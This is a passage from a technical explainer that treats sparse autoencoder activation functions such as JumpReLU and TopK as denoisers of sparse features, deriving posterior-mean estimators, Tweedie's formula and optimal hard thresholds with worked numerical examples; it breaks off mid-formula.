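# JumpReLU, TopK and hard thresholding in sparse autoencoders, judged as denoisers of sparse features

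## What does it mean to call a sparse autoencoder's activation a denoiser?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger network as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers mostly train SAEs on language models, which turn each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called activation vectors, at each layer. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers hope the dictionary directions are easier to interpret, with one for text in French, say, and another for mentions of dogs.

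An SAE computes one score per dictionary direction, passes the scores through an activation function that sets most of them to zero, and adds up the directions whose scores are not zero. The scores are noisy for geometric reasons, so the activation function is doing what statisticians call denoising when it estimates a quantity that is usually zero from a noisy measurement of it. The commonly used functions (ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK) are different estimators of that quantity, and we can ask how far each falls short of the best possible one.

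### Features, directions and superposition

Work on SAEs starts from a hypothesis about how networks store information. A feature is some property of the input, and each feature i has its own direction dᵢ in the space of activation vectors, taken here to have length 1. The activation vector x is a weighted sum of these directions:

x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

The weight aᵢ is the feature's true magnitude on that input, and it is zero when the feature is absent. A layer with n coordinates can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on artificial data and found that they use these extra directions to store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. When the features were rarely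 active, a network with two dimensions stored five of them, arranged as a pentagon.

When two features have directions that are not perpendicular, they interfere, so activity in one makes the other look slightly active too. Elhage and colleagues argue that networks can tolerate this when features are sparse, because features that are rarely active rarely disturb one another. They also say it is very unclear how much of their results from toy models carries over to real networks, where the idea that features correspond to directions remains a hypothesis.

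### The encoder, the activation function and the decoder

An SAE has three steps:

z = Wx + b  (encoder)

f = σ(z)  (activation function)

x̂ = Df + c  (decoder)

The encoder matrix W and bias b turn the activation vector x into pre-activations z, one score per dictionary entry. The activation function σ turns these scores into a list f with few non-zero entries. The decoder adds up the columns of D, which are the dictionary directions, with weights f, then adds a constant c to give x̂, a reconstruction of x. The dictionary has many more entries than x has dimensions. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 16 million entries on GPT-4 activations.

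*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) calls the learned directions "latents" to distinguish them from the features that the language model is supposed to contain. A latent is not guaranteed to correspond to any one feature. When we treat the activation function as a denoiser, we assume that it does, and ask only how well the SAE estimates the feature's magnitude once it has the right direction.

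### Where the noise comes from

Take a layer with two dimensions and three features, whose directions lie at 0°, 60° and 120°. Neighbouring directions have an inner product of ½, and the outer pair has −½. On some input the first feature has magnitude 4, the third has magnitude 1 and the second is absent, so x = 4d₁ + d₃. The simplest encoder scores each feature by the inner product of x with that feature's own direction. The results are plain arithmetic:

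| Feature | True magnitude | Interference | Pre-activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | ½·0 − ½·1 = −0.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 0 | ½·4 + ½·1 = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1 | −½·4 + ½·0 = −2 | −1 |

The first score is a little low. The second feature is absent and still scores 2.5, while the third is present and scores below zero, so no threshold can keep the third and drop the second. In general, with this encoder,

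zᵢ = aᵢ + Σⱼ (dᵢ · dⱼ) aⱼ, summed over the other features j.

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly splits a linear readout into signal, cross-talk from other features, and a residual that the features do not account for.

The harm from cross-talk depends on the arrangement. Shi and colleagues consider three directions at 120° to one another, so that every overlap is −½, with nonnegative magnitudes. If one feature is active, all the interference is negative, and setting negative scores to zero recovers the magnitudes exactly. If all three are active at equal strength, the directions cancel and x is the zero vector, so no decoder can distinguish it from an input with no active features.

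Training can reduce some of the interference between features by tilting the rows of W away from the feature directions, but no choice of W removes all of it. The matrix of overlaps between encoder rows and feature directions has rank at most n, so with more than n features it cannot be the identity matrix.

### Why the noise looks Gaussian

In the three-feature example, the interference on any one score comes from two other features and takes only a few distinct values. In a wide layer, the interference is a sum over many features, most of them absent, each with a small positive or negative overlap. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent contributions is approximately Gaussian if none of them dominates.

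A short calculation, which is not a published result, indicates how many contributions are enough for their sum to be close to Gaussian. It assumes that the other features are active independently and rarely, all with the same magnitude and with overlaps of the same size. The excess kurtosis of the sum, which measures how much heavier its tails are than a Gaussian's, is then about one divided by the average number of active features. It is 0.5 with an average of two active features and 0.05 with twenty, compared with 0 for an exact Gaussian. Unequal overlaps and magnitudes slow the approach to a Gaussian. For example, if the overlaps follow a Gaussian distribution around zero, the excess kurtosis is three times as large.

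This gives the scalar model on which the comparison of activation functions rests:

z = a + noise, where the noise is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ² and is independent of a.

The feature is present with probability p. When it is present, its magnitude a follows a continuous distribution (the slab), and otherwise a is zero (the spike). Statisticians call this a spike-and-slab prior. We also assume that the encoder has the right scale, so that a feature of magnitude 4 scores 4 on average, and that its bias removes any constant part of the interference.

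The Gaussian shape is an assumption, and it can fail in at least three ways. Features in language occur together, so they are not independent. A single neighbour with a large overlap adds a separate bump to the distribution, much as feature 1 did for feature 2 in the table. And the central limit theorem is least accurate in the tails of the noise, where the threshold for a rare feature sits. Anyone who knew all the other magnitudes could also compute the interference and subtract it, so it is noise only to a function that receives one score at a time. A later section covers how large the interference is and what changes when better decoding reduces it.

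### The activation functions, applied to one list

Suppose that an input has six pre-activations: 5.0, 2.4, 1.6, 0.7, −0.4 and −3.0. With a threshold θ of 2 and a count k of 3, the functions give:

| Function | Rule for a score z | Output for the six scores |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(z, 0) | 5.0, 2.4, 1.6, 0.7, 0, 0 |
| Soft thresholding | max(z − θ, 0) | 3.0, 0.4, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Hard thresholding | z if z > θ or z < −θ, otherwise 0 | 5.0, 2.4, 0, 0, 0, −3.0 |
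| JumpReLU | z if z > θ, otherwise 0 | 5.0, 2.4, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| TopK | z if it is among the k largest for this input, otherwise 0 | 5.0, 2.4, 1.6, 0, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK | z if it is among the n × k largest in a batch of n inputs, otherwise 0 | depends on the batch |

A ReLU does soft thresholding when the encoder bias is lowered by θ. It removes small scores and subtracts θ from the rest, so with θ = 2, a score of 2.4 becomes 0.4. JumpReLU is hard thresholding on the positive side only, with a separate θ for each feature, so it leaves 2.4 unchanged. TopK has no fixed threshold. It keeps 1.6 on this input because only two scores are larger, but it would drop 1.6 on an input where enough other scores were larger.

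BatchTopK selects scores across a batch, so the example needs a second input, with scores 6.1, 4.2, 3.3, 2.9, 0.2 and −1.0. With k = 3 and a batch of two, the rule keeps the six largest of the twelve scores, four from the second input and two (5.0 and 2.4) from the first. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) introduced the rule in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* so that inputs with more in them could use more features. After training, they replace the batch rule with a single threshold for all features, which is the smallest surviving score (2.4 in this batch) averaged over many batches. A BatchTopK SAE in use is therefore a JumpReLU SAE with the same θ for every feature. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same method.

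In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) took JumpReLU from a 2019 paper by Erichson and colleagues and applied it to SAEs. Gao and colleagues took TopK from the k-sparse autoencoders of Makhzani and Frey (2013) and applied it to language models. Researchers still use both in 2026. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained JumpReLU SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, and Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on a distilled DeepSeek reasoning model in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*.

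TopK implementations differ slightly in how they rank scores. Cheng and colleagues rank by absolute value, so in the list above −3.0 would be in the top three, ahead of 1.6, and a ReLU would then remove it. Gao and colleagues rank by plain value and add a ReLU as a precaution, though they report that it makes no visible difference to training because the k largest scores are almost always positive.

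The original argument for JumpReLU was an informal denoising argument. Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate it with a feature whose pre-activation is high when the feature is present and low, but not always negative, when it is absent. A ReLU lets through the low positive pre-activations, which are false alarms. Lowering the encoder bias removes them but makes the estimated magnitude too small when the feature is present. A threshold separate from the bias removes them without changing the high pre-activations. The argument is persuasive, but it assumes that a pre-activation above the threshold is the right estimate of the feature's magnitude. The scalar model can be used to check this assumption.

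### The yardstick

Let g(z) be any rule that turns a pre-activation into an estimate of the magnitude. Its mean squared error is the average of (g(z) − a)² over all inputs. Among all such rules the best is the posterior mean η*(z), the average true magnitude over all the inputs on which the score is z. The next section derives its formula. For comparing activation functions it is enough to know that η* exists, because of a textbook identity (E stands for the average over inputs):

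E[(g(z) − a)²] = E[(η*(z) − a)²] + E[(g(z) − η*(z))²]

The proof takes three lines.

1. Write g(z) − a as (g(z) − η*(z)) + (η*(z) − a) and square it. This gives the two terms on the right plus the cross term 2(g(z) − η*(z))(η*(z) − a).
2. Among inputs with the same score z, the first factor of the cross term is a constant, and the second averages to η*(z) − E[a | z], which is zero by the definition of η*.
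3. So the cross term averages to zero at every z, and therefore overall.

The first term on the right is the lowest error that any function of the score can achieve. The second term, the excess risk, is the squared difference between g(z) and η*(z), averaged over the distribution of z.

Small numbers make the identity concrete. Imagine 100 inputs on which the score is 3. On 60 of them the feature is absent, and on 40 it has magnitude 2.5. The posterior mean at this score is 0.4 × 2.5 = 1. Three estimates compare as follows:

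| Estimate at z = 3 | Mean squared error | Distance from the posterior mean, squared |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the score: 3 | 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 5.5 | 4 |
| Set it to zero: 0 | 0.4 × 6.25 = 2.5 | 1 |
| Posterior mean: 1 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2.25 = 1.5 | 0 |

In each row, the error is 1.5 plus the value in the last column. A hard threshold can produce only the first two options, and at this score both have a larger error than a compromise that is wrong on all 100 inputs.

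A rule's excess risk depends on how often each score occurs as well as how far off the rule is at that score. Being off by 0.1 on 90 percent of scores adds 0.009 to the excess risk, and being off by 1 on 1 percent of scores adds 0.01. Features are absent most of the time, so small errors near zero can add up to as much as large errors on strong features.

The identity doesn't require Gaussian noise or a particular slab, which are assumed only to compute η*. It does assume that g depends on z alone. This is not true of TopK and BatchTopK, because whether they keep a score depends on the other scores. The identity still holds for them if the other scores give no further information about a once z is known. The scalar model meets this condition when the features and noises are all independent.

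Another Bayesian standard, besides the posterior mean, is the most probable set of magnitudes given the activation vector. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) derives the objective of sparse coding, the older method that SAEs approximate in a single pass, from a model with Gaussian noise and a prior that favours sparse codes. The solution to that objective is the most probable set of magnitudes. This can be far from the posterior mean. In the example of the 100 inputs, the most probable magnitude is 0 and the posterior mean is 1. Which is the better estimate depends on how one scores mistakes, and the posterior mean is best under squared error.

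### Reconstructing an input is not recovering a magnitude

An SAE is trained to minimize the squared reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖², usually with a penalty for using many dictionary entries. The original ReLU SAEs penalize the sum of the outputs (L1). JumpReLU SAEs penalize the number of non-zero outputs (L0) and learn their thresholds with straight-through gradients, which replace a derivative that is zero almost everywhere. TopK SAEs need no penalty because k fixes the number of non-zero outputs. None of these losses includes the true magnitudes, which are unknown for a real language model, so judging the activation function by its error on a is the analyst's choice.

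An SAE can reconstruct its input perfectly and still get the feature magnitudes wrong. In the three-direction example, d₂ = d₁ + d₃, so 4d₁ + d₃ equals 3d₁ + d₂. If the true magnitudes are (4, 0, 1), an SAE with activations (3, 1, 0) has no reconstruction error and uses the same number of features. Its activations also sum to 4 instead of 5, so the L1 penalty is lower for the wrong answer.

A line of algebra shows what happened. If the dictionary holds the true directions and eᵢ is the error in magnitude i, then

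‖x − x̂‖² = Σᵢ eᵢ² + Σ (dᵢ · dⱼ) eᵢeⱼ, with the second sum over all ordered pairs of different features.

The first sum is the error in the magnitudes. In the example it is 3 and the second sum is −3, so they cancel. When the directions are perpendicular, the second sum is zero and the two aims coincide. In superposition, each overlap may be small, but there are so many pairs that the second sum can still be large.

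Experiments with artificial data show a related gap between reconstruction and feature recovery on a larger scale. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) points out that only synthetic models allow a direct check against the true features, and *SynthSAEBench* (2026) accordingly scores reconstruction and feature recovery separately. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. JumpReLU SAEs, BatchTopK SAEs and a nested variant of BatchTopK explained 67 to 73 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. TopK recovered nearly all of them in the simpler of two settings, and in the other setting every design found only the most frequent ones. These results show that good reconstruction is weak evidence of recovery, but they do not rank the functions as denoisers, because the test scored directions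 and not magnitudes.

Sparsity is another separate aim, and the posterior mean does not achieve it. With Gaussian noise, no score rules out that the feature is present, so the posterior mean is almost never exactly zero. An SAE that used it would give nearly every feature in its dictionary a small non-zero magnitude on every input. This may minimize squared error, but nobody can read a list of millions of active features, so a threshold that returns exact zeros may be worth using even if it is less accurate.

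A low squared error also doesn't make a feature interpretable. Gao and colleagues say that better reconstruction at a given sparsity is not the end goal. They give the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE with one active entry per input, which could store every possible activation vector in its dictionary and reconstruct perfectly without explaining anything. Lieberum and colleagues add that there is no consensus on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality.

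## What is the best possible denoiser for a sparse feature?

The best denoiser under squared error is the posterior mean η*, and its formula depends on the slab, the distribution of an active feature's magnitudes. Mohamed, Heller and Ghahramani (2012), in *Bayesian and L1 Approaches for Sparse Unsupervised Learning*, say the slab is most often uniform or Gaussian. We start with a Gaussian slab centred on zero because it gives short formulas, though it isn't realistic for an SAE because it makes half the magnitudes negative. We cover non-negative slabs at the end of the section.

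### The posterior mean as a product

An absent feature has magnitude zero, so only the inputs on which the feature is active contribute to the average:

η*(z) = P(active | z) × E[a | z, active]

The first factor is the probability that the feature is active given its score, and the second is its expected magnitude if it is active. Johnstone and Silverman (2004), in *Needles and Straw in Haystacks*, write the posterior mean in the same form for any symmetric, single-peaked slab.

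Bayes' rule gives the first factor. Let n(z) be the density of the noise, which is also the density of the score when the feature is absent, and let g(z) be the density of the score when the feature is active. The odds that the feature is active are

odds(z) = p/(1 − p) × g(z)/n(z),

and the probability is odds/(1 + odds). With a Gaussian slab of variance τ², the score of an active feature is the sum of two independent Gaussians, so g is Gaussian with variance σ² + τ². Substituting the two densities gives

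odds(z) = p/(1 − p) × √(σ²/(σ² + τ²)) × exp(τ²z² / (2σ²(σ² + τ²))).

The first term is the odds before seeing the score. The square root is below 1 because a wide slab spreads its probability over more scores, so each gets less. The exponential is the evidence from the score, which grows with z².

The second factor is a straight line:

E[a | z, active] = τ²/(σ² + τ²) × z

The slope is below 1 because small magnitudes are more common than large ones under this slab. Among active inputs with a score of 6, noise pushed the score above the magnitude more often than below it.

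The rate p appears only in the first factor, so it has no effect on the estimated size of a feature that is certainly active. Goodfellow, Courville and Bengio (2012), in *Spike-and-Slab Sparse Coding for Unsupervised Feature Discovery*, give this separation as a reason to prefer a spike-and-slab prior to the Laplace prior that corresponds to an L1 penalty. They see little reason to tie how rarely units are active to how much the active ones shrink, but a Laplace prior controls both with one parameter.

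### Two examples

Two examples are used throughout the discussion below. In both, the feature is active on 10 percent of inputs (p = 0.1) and the noise variance is 1. The slab variance is 9 in the weak-signal example and 99 in the strong-signal example. The numbers below are calculated from the formulas above and are not published results.

For a score of 3 in the weak-signal example, the prior odds are 1/9, the square root is √(1/10) ≈ 0.316, and the exponential is exp(0.45 × 9) ≈ 57.4. Their product is the posterior odds, 2.02, so the feature is active with probability 2.02/3.02 ≈ 0.67. If it is active, its expected magnitude is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. The posterior mean is therefore 0.67 × 2.7 ≈ 1.8.

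| Score z | P(active), weak | η*, weak | P(active), strong | η*, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.80 | 0.49 | 1.45 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 3.53 | 0.97 | 3.83 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 4.50 | 1.00 | 4.95 |

The output is close to zero for small scores, but exactly zero only at z = 0. For large scores the feature is almost certainly active, and the output follows the line τ²/(σ² + τ²) × z, which has slope 0.9 in the weak example and 0.99 in the strong one. Between these ranges the output rises steeply but smoothly. In the weak example, the probability that the feature is active rises from 0.1 at z = 1.6 to 0.5 at z = 2.73 and 0.9 at z = 3.5, and the output has a maximum slope of 2.2.

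A wider slab doesn't make the switch much sharper. In the strong example, the probability that the feature is active rises from 0.1 to 0.9 between z = 2.2 and z = 3.7, still 1.5 standard deviations of the noise. The midpoint moves up to about 3.0. A score of 3 is weaker evidence of an active feature when active features are typically stronger, because a feature whose magnitudes are usually around 10 rarely produces a score of 3, while the noise on absent features is unchanged.

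### The minimum error

The smallest possible mean squared error is the variance of the magnitude given the score, averaged over scores. With a Gaussian slab it splits into two parts. Writing w for P(active | z) and m for E[a | z, active],

minimum error = p × σ²τ²/(σ² + τ²) + average of w(1 − w)m².

The first part would remain even if we knew which features were active, because the noise would still blur their magnitudes. The second part is the extra error from not knowing which features are active. The factor w(1 − w) is largest when the feature is as likely to be present as absent, and m² weights it by the size of the mistake.

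| | Weak signal | Strong signal |
|---|---|---|
| Error with the active set known | 0.090 | 0.099 |
| Added error from not knowing it | 0.116 | 0.074 |
| Minimum error | 0.206 | 0.173 |
| Error if every output is zero | 0.9 | 9.9 |
| Error if every score passes unchanged | 1 | 1 |

More than half of the minimum error in the weak example comes from uncertainty about whether the feature is active. About 35 percent of active inputs in that example have scores (of either sign) in the range where the probability of being active is between 0.1 and 0.9. In the strong example, the share is about 12 percent, which is why the minimum error is lower even though the signal is much larger.

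### Tweedie's formula

The posterior mean can also be written in terms of how often each score occurs. Let f(z) be the overall density of scores, from active and absent inputs together. It is the average of n(z − a) over the prior distribution of a. Since n is Gaussian, its derivative is n′(z − a) = −((z − a)/σ²) n(z − a). Averaging both sides over a gives

f′(z) = −f(z) × (z − η*(z))/σ²,

which rearranges to

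η*(z) = z + σ² × d/dz log f(z).

This is Tweedie's formula, which Robbins first reported in 1956, according to *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011). The second term corrects for noise. It subtracts a lot where the density of scores falls steeply, because most inputs with a given score there have a true magnitude below that score, and almost nothing where the density is nearly flat. If the feature were never active, f would be the noise density, log f would have slope −z/σ², and the output would be zero at every score.

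The prior enters the formula only through f. *Local Kernels that Approximate Bayesian Regularization and Proximal Operators* (2018) describes f as the prior blurred by the Gaussian noise, and we can estimate this blurred version directly from many scores. Geneticists do this to correct the estimated effects of DNA variants, because the largest estimates in a long list tend to be too large. The survey *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse* describes a method that estimates the density of all the scores and then applies Tweedie's formula to each one. In principle the same method would work on a histogram of an SAE's pre-activations if we knew the noise variance, but that variance is hard to estimate because nobody observes the interference separately from the feature.

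### Why no thresholding function can be a posterior mean

Differentiating Tweedie's formula once more, and using the second derivative of the Gaussian in the same way, gives

η*′(z) = Var(a | z)/σ².

The slope of the posterior mean at a given score is the variance of the magnitude among inputs with that score, divided by the noise variance. In the weak example, the noise variance is 1 and the magnitude has a variance of 2.2 among inputs with a score of 3, so the slope there is 2.2.

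A variance cannot be negative, so η* never decreases. It could be flat over an interval only if the score determined the magnitude exactly. Under Gaussian noise, every magnitude that was possible before seeing the score is still possible afterwards, so this happens only when the prior puts all its probability on one value. For every other prior, η* is strictly increasing and so cannot be zero over a whole interval. It also cannot jump, because averaging over Gaussian noise makes f smooth, and f is positive everywhere.

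Hard thresholding, JumpReLU, soft thresholding and ReLU all output zero over a range of inputs, and the first two also jump at their thresholds. With Gaussian noise, none of the four is the posterior mean for any sparse prior.

*On Bayesian Estimation and Proximity Operators* (Gribonval and Nikolova, 2018) states the result for whole vectors of scores. If the noises are independent Gaussians of equal variance, the posterior mean is infinitely differentiable and no two score vectors have the same posterior mean. The only condition on the prior is that it is not confined to a hyperplane, so features may depend on one another in any way. The vector result applies to TopK, which treats the scores of an input together. TopK cannot be the posterior mean under these conditions, because its output jumps when two scores swap places at the edge of the top k and stays the same when a score changes but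 remains below the cut.

Gribonval and Nikolova also show that the posterior mean under Gaussian noise always minimises an objective of the form ½(z − a)² plus a penalty on a. This penalty generally differs from the one that gives the most probable magnitude under the same prior. It also cannot be the L1 penalty, whose minimiser is soft thresholding, or the L0 penalty, whose minimiser is hard thresholding. They warn against assuming that a choice of penalty reflects a belief about the data. People mostly use L1 because it produces zeros, and can do so without having to believe that magnitudes follow a Laplace distribution.

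All of this depends on the noise being Gaussian. Suppose instead that the noise is uniform between −1 and 1 and that active magnitudes are uniform between 5 and 10. A score below 1 means that the feature is absent, and scores between 1 and 4 never occur. For a score between 6 and 9, the average magnitude equals the score. A hard threshold at 2 therefore matches the posterior mean at every score except those near 5 or 10. So a jump is a good choice when there is a gap between the scores of absent and active features, but Gaussian noise always partly fills that gap.

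### The posterior median does threshold

A different measure of error gives a different best estimator. The posterior median minimises the mean absolute error, and Johnstone and Silverman prove that with a spike-and-slab prior it is a thresholding rule. Roughly, the median stays at zero until the probability of a positive magnitude exceeds one half (or, for negative scores, the probability of a negative one). With noise of variance 1 and a slab symmetric around zero, they find that the threshold t satisfies

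1/p = 1 + (g₊(t) − g₋(t))/n(t),

where g₊ and g₋ are the parts of g that come from positive and negative magnitudes. The threshold falls steadily from infinity to zero as p goes from 0 to 1. Bochkina and Sapatinas (2005), in *On the Posterior Median Estimators of Possibly Sparse Sequences*, work out the median explicitly for Gaussian and Laplace slabs.

In the weak example, the threshold is 2.73, almost exactly where the feature becomes more likely present than absent. Above the threshold, the median rises continuously, but steeply enough to look like a jump, from 0 at z = 2.73 to 1.2 at z = 2.8 and 2.1 at z = 3. At z = 4 it is 3.57, close to the posterior mean of 3.53.

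The posterior mean is almost never exactly zero, and how much this matters depends on the measure of error. Johnstone and Silverman measure errors by their q-th power, with q = 2 for squared error. For q above 1, the posterior mean has the same kind of guarantee as thresholding rules. It loses that guarantee when q is 1 or less, because those measures give more relative weight to small errors, and the posterior mean makes a small error on nearly every absent feature.

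Their simulations seem at first to contradict the claim that the posterior mean is best under squared error. They generated sequences of 1,000 values in which 5, 50 or 500 were non-zero, all equal to 3, 4, 5 or 7, and added noise of variance 1. They then estimated p and the scale of a Laplace slab from the data. The posterior median had the lower total squared error in nine of the twelve settings and the posterior mean in two, with one tie. With 50 values of 7, for example, the totals were 73 for the median and 85 for the mean. (Hard thresholding at the median's threshold did worse than the median in all twelve.)

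The apparent contradiction comes from using the wrong prior. The method assumed a symmetric Laplace distribution for the non-zero values, but they were all the same positive number. The posterior mean is only guaranteed to be best when it uses the distribution that generated the data. When both use the same wrong prior, the posterior median can beat the mean. The slab of a real feature is unknown, so a practical estimator that assumes one may fall short of η*.

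### What changes when magnitudes cannot be negative

The SAEs in common use report non-negative magnitudes, so a realistic slab lies on the positive side. The product formula still holds, and so do the results on smoothness and slope, but both factors change. Tweedie's formula also applies to the active inputs alone, which gives a general expression for the second factor:

E[a | z, active] = z + σ² × d/dz log g(z)

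Mohamed and colleagues call the exponential distribution the natural choice for variables that have to be positive. If the slab has density λe^(−λa), its mean is 1/λ. Let μ = z − λσ², and let φ and Φ be the density and cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian. Then

odds(z) = p/(1 − p) × λσ × Φ(μ/σ)/φ(μ/σ)

E[a | z, active] = μ + σ × φ(μ/σ)/Φ(μ/σ).

The last term keeps the estimate positive and quickly approaches zero as z grows. For large scores, the denoiser therefore subtracts a fixed amount, λσ², with an exponential slab, whereas it subtracts a fixed proportion of the score with a Gaussian slab.

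If the slab is uniform between 0 and U, the second factor is

E[a | z, active] = z + σ × [φ(z/σ) − φ((z − U)/σ)] / [Φ(z/σ) − Φ((z − U)/σ)].

It stays close to z in the middle of the range and levels off towards U for large scores. If the feature always has the same magnitude c when active, only its presence is in doubt, and the posterior mean is an S-shaped logistic curve:

η*(z) = c / (1 + ((1 − p)/p) × exp((c² − 2cz)/(2σ²)))

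The next table compares the four slabs with p = 0.1 and noise variance 1. Each has a mean squared magnitude of 9, as in the weak example, so the exponential has mean 2.12, the uniform runs from 0 to 5.20 and the fixed magnitude is 3. These values are also new calculations.

| Slab | z = 1 | z = 2 | z = 3 | z = 4 | z = 6 | z = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.05 | 0.32 | 1.80 | 3.53 | 5.40 | 9.00 |
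| Exponential | 0.10 | 0.47 | 1.94 | 3.48 | 5.53 | 9.53 |
| Uniform | 0.09 | 0.57 | 2.45 | 3.75 | 4.63 | 5.00 |
| Fixed magnitude | 0.07 | 1.00 | 2.73 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The Gaussian slab turns a score of −3 into −1.80, while the three non-negative slabs turn it into a value between 0 and 0.01. Setting every negative score to zero, as JumpReLU does, is therefore almost exactly right for a non-negative feature. At a score of 2 or 3, the non-negative slabs give larger outputs than the Gaussian, partly because the Gaussian puts half its probability on negative magnitudes.

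The slabs' estimates differ most at large scores. The difference hardly matters for a feature of fixed magnitude 3, since a score of 10 would require noise seven standard deviations above its mean. It matters more for a slab with some spread. Goodfellow and colleagues give each feature a Gaussian slab with its own mean, so the estimate for an active feature shrinks towards that mean instead of zero. With a slab of mean 3 and variance 1, if the feature is certainly active, a score of 5 becomes 4 and a score of 2 becomes 2.5, so the best estimate of a magnitude can be larger than its score.

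If the slab is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large magnitudes are uncommon but not negligible, the best denoiser leaves large scores almost unchanged. When the slab's density falls off like 1/a² for large a, the slope of log g is about −2/z, so the denoiser subtracts about 2σ²/z from a large score z. With noise variance 1, a score of 10 becomes about 9.8 and a score of 100 becomes about 99.98. JumpReLU and TopK keep large scores as they are, which is close to optimal for such a feature.

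Johnstone and Silverman exclude the Gaussian slab from their theory for this reason. They want guarantees that hold even when the signal doesn't come from the assumed prior, which requires the shrinkage to stay bounded however large the score is. Suppose that a feature with an assumed slab variance of 9 occasionally reaches a magnitude of 30. The estimate would average about 27 with the Gaussian slab, an error of three noise standard deviations, and about 29.5 with the exponential slab in the table. A uniform slab would do much worse, since its estimate can never exceed 5.20. Bochkina and Sapatinas make the same objection to slabs of limited range, which exclude large values that may be important.

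The best denoiser also depends on the tails of the noise. When the noise has heavier tails than the slab, a very large score is more likely to come from noise than from a very strong feature. Bochkina and Sapatinas find that with Laplace noise and a Gaussian slab, the posterior median levels off at a constant as the score grows. In an SAE, interference from one strongly active neighbour with a large overlap could produce such a tail, and an activation function that passes large scores unchanged would then output that interference at full size.

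## Where should a hard threshold sit, and what does it lose?

A hard threshold either keeps a score z or sets it to zero. The posterior mean η*(z) usually lies between zero and z, so the best threshold keeps the score only when η*(z) is closer to z than to zero. The thresholds and errors in the examples below are new calculations, not published results.

### The keep-or-drop rule

At a given score z, the avoidable part of the error is the squared distance between the output and the posterior mean. It is (z − η*(z))² if we keep the score and η*(z)² if we drop it. For a positive score, keeping is better when

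(z − η*(z))² < η*(z)², which simplifies to η*(z) > z/2.

So a score is worth keeping when the posterior mean is more than half of it. The best threshold is where the two options tie:

η*(θ) = θ/2

In the weak-signal example, the posterior mean at a score of 2.5 is 0.83, which is less than half the score (1.25), so we drop the score. At a score of 3 it is 1.80, which is more than half (1.5), so we keep it. The tie is at θ = 2.82, where the posterior mean is 1.41. The output jumps from 0 to 2.82 there, so it differs from the posterior mean by 1.41 on either side of the threshold. In general, this difference is θ/2.

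For a Gaussian slab we can solve for the threshold exactly. When the slab variance τ² is larger than the noise variance σ²,

θ² = 2σ²(1 + σ²/τ²) × ln[ (1 − p)/p × √(1 + τ²/σ²) × (τ² + σ²)/(τ² − σ²) ].

If τ² is no larger than σ², the posterior mean never exceeds half the score, so the best hard threshold is infinite and the feature is always off.

The rule is implicit in older work on wavelets, which represent signals and images using coefficients that are mostly near zero. *Minimum risk thresholds for data with heavy noise* (Jansen, 2005) gives an equation for the hard threshold that minimizes squared error on a fixed list of true values. The equation implies that the posterior mean at this threshold is half the threshold, under a prior that gives equal weight to each value on the list and to its negative. A similar factor of one half appears in the threshold gradient that Rajamanoharan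 and colleagues derive for JumpReLU, which a later section covers.

The rule relies on η*(z)/z crossing one half only once. This holds for a Gaussian slab, because the ratio keeps rising with the score, but it can fail for slabs of limited range. For example, if an active feature always has magnitude 3, a score of 7 is further from 3 than zero is, so setting it to zero would be better. With p = 0.1 and noise variance 1, it is best to keep only scores between 2.0 and 6.0. Scores above 6 are too rare under Gaussian noise for this to matter much, but strong interference from a neighbouring feature could make them more common.

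### A line above the threshold

An SAE isn't restricted to reporting the score unchanged. Its encoder weights and biases are learned, so it can multiply a feature's score by a constant and add an offset before applying JumpReLU. Measured against the original score, the output is

0 if z ≤ θ, and αz + β if z > θ.

Hard thresholding has α = 1 and β = 0, and soft thresholding has α = 1 and β = −θ. JumpReLU can produce any line that is positive at the threshold, because its output there equals its own threshold parameter.

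Gated SAEs, which came shortly before JumpReLU SAEs, make this freedom explicit. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) splits the encoder into two paths, one that determines whether a feature is active and one that estimates its magnitude. Both use the same direction for each feature, but the magnitude path has its own scale and bias. The paper shows that this design is equivalent to a single encoder followed by a function with a jump.

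The keep-or-drop rule extends to any positive output, keeping it when the posterior mean is more than half its value. With a Gaussian slab, a natural choice is α = τ²/(σ² + τ²) and β = 0, which makes the output the expected magnitude of a feature known to be active. The posterior mean is this output times the probability that the feature is active, so the rule keeps the output exactly when that probability exceeds one half.

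Statisticians know this version from regression, where the problem is to choose which variables to include in a model. Barbieri and Berger (2004), in *Optimal Predictive Model Selection*, looked for the single model that predicts best under squared error, for cases where some outside constraint rules out averaging over all models. They expected it to be the most probable model. Instead they found that, when the variables are uncorrelated, it consists of every variable whose probability of belonging is at least one half. In the notation used here, the excess error from their choice at a score z is

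(αz)² × (l − P(active | z))²,

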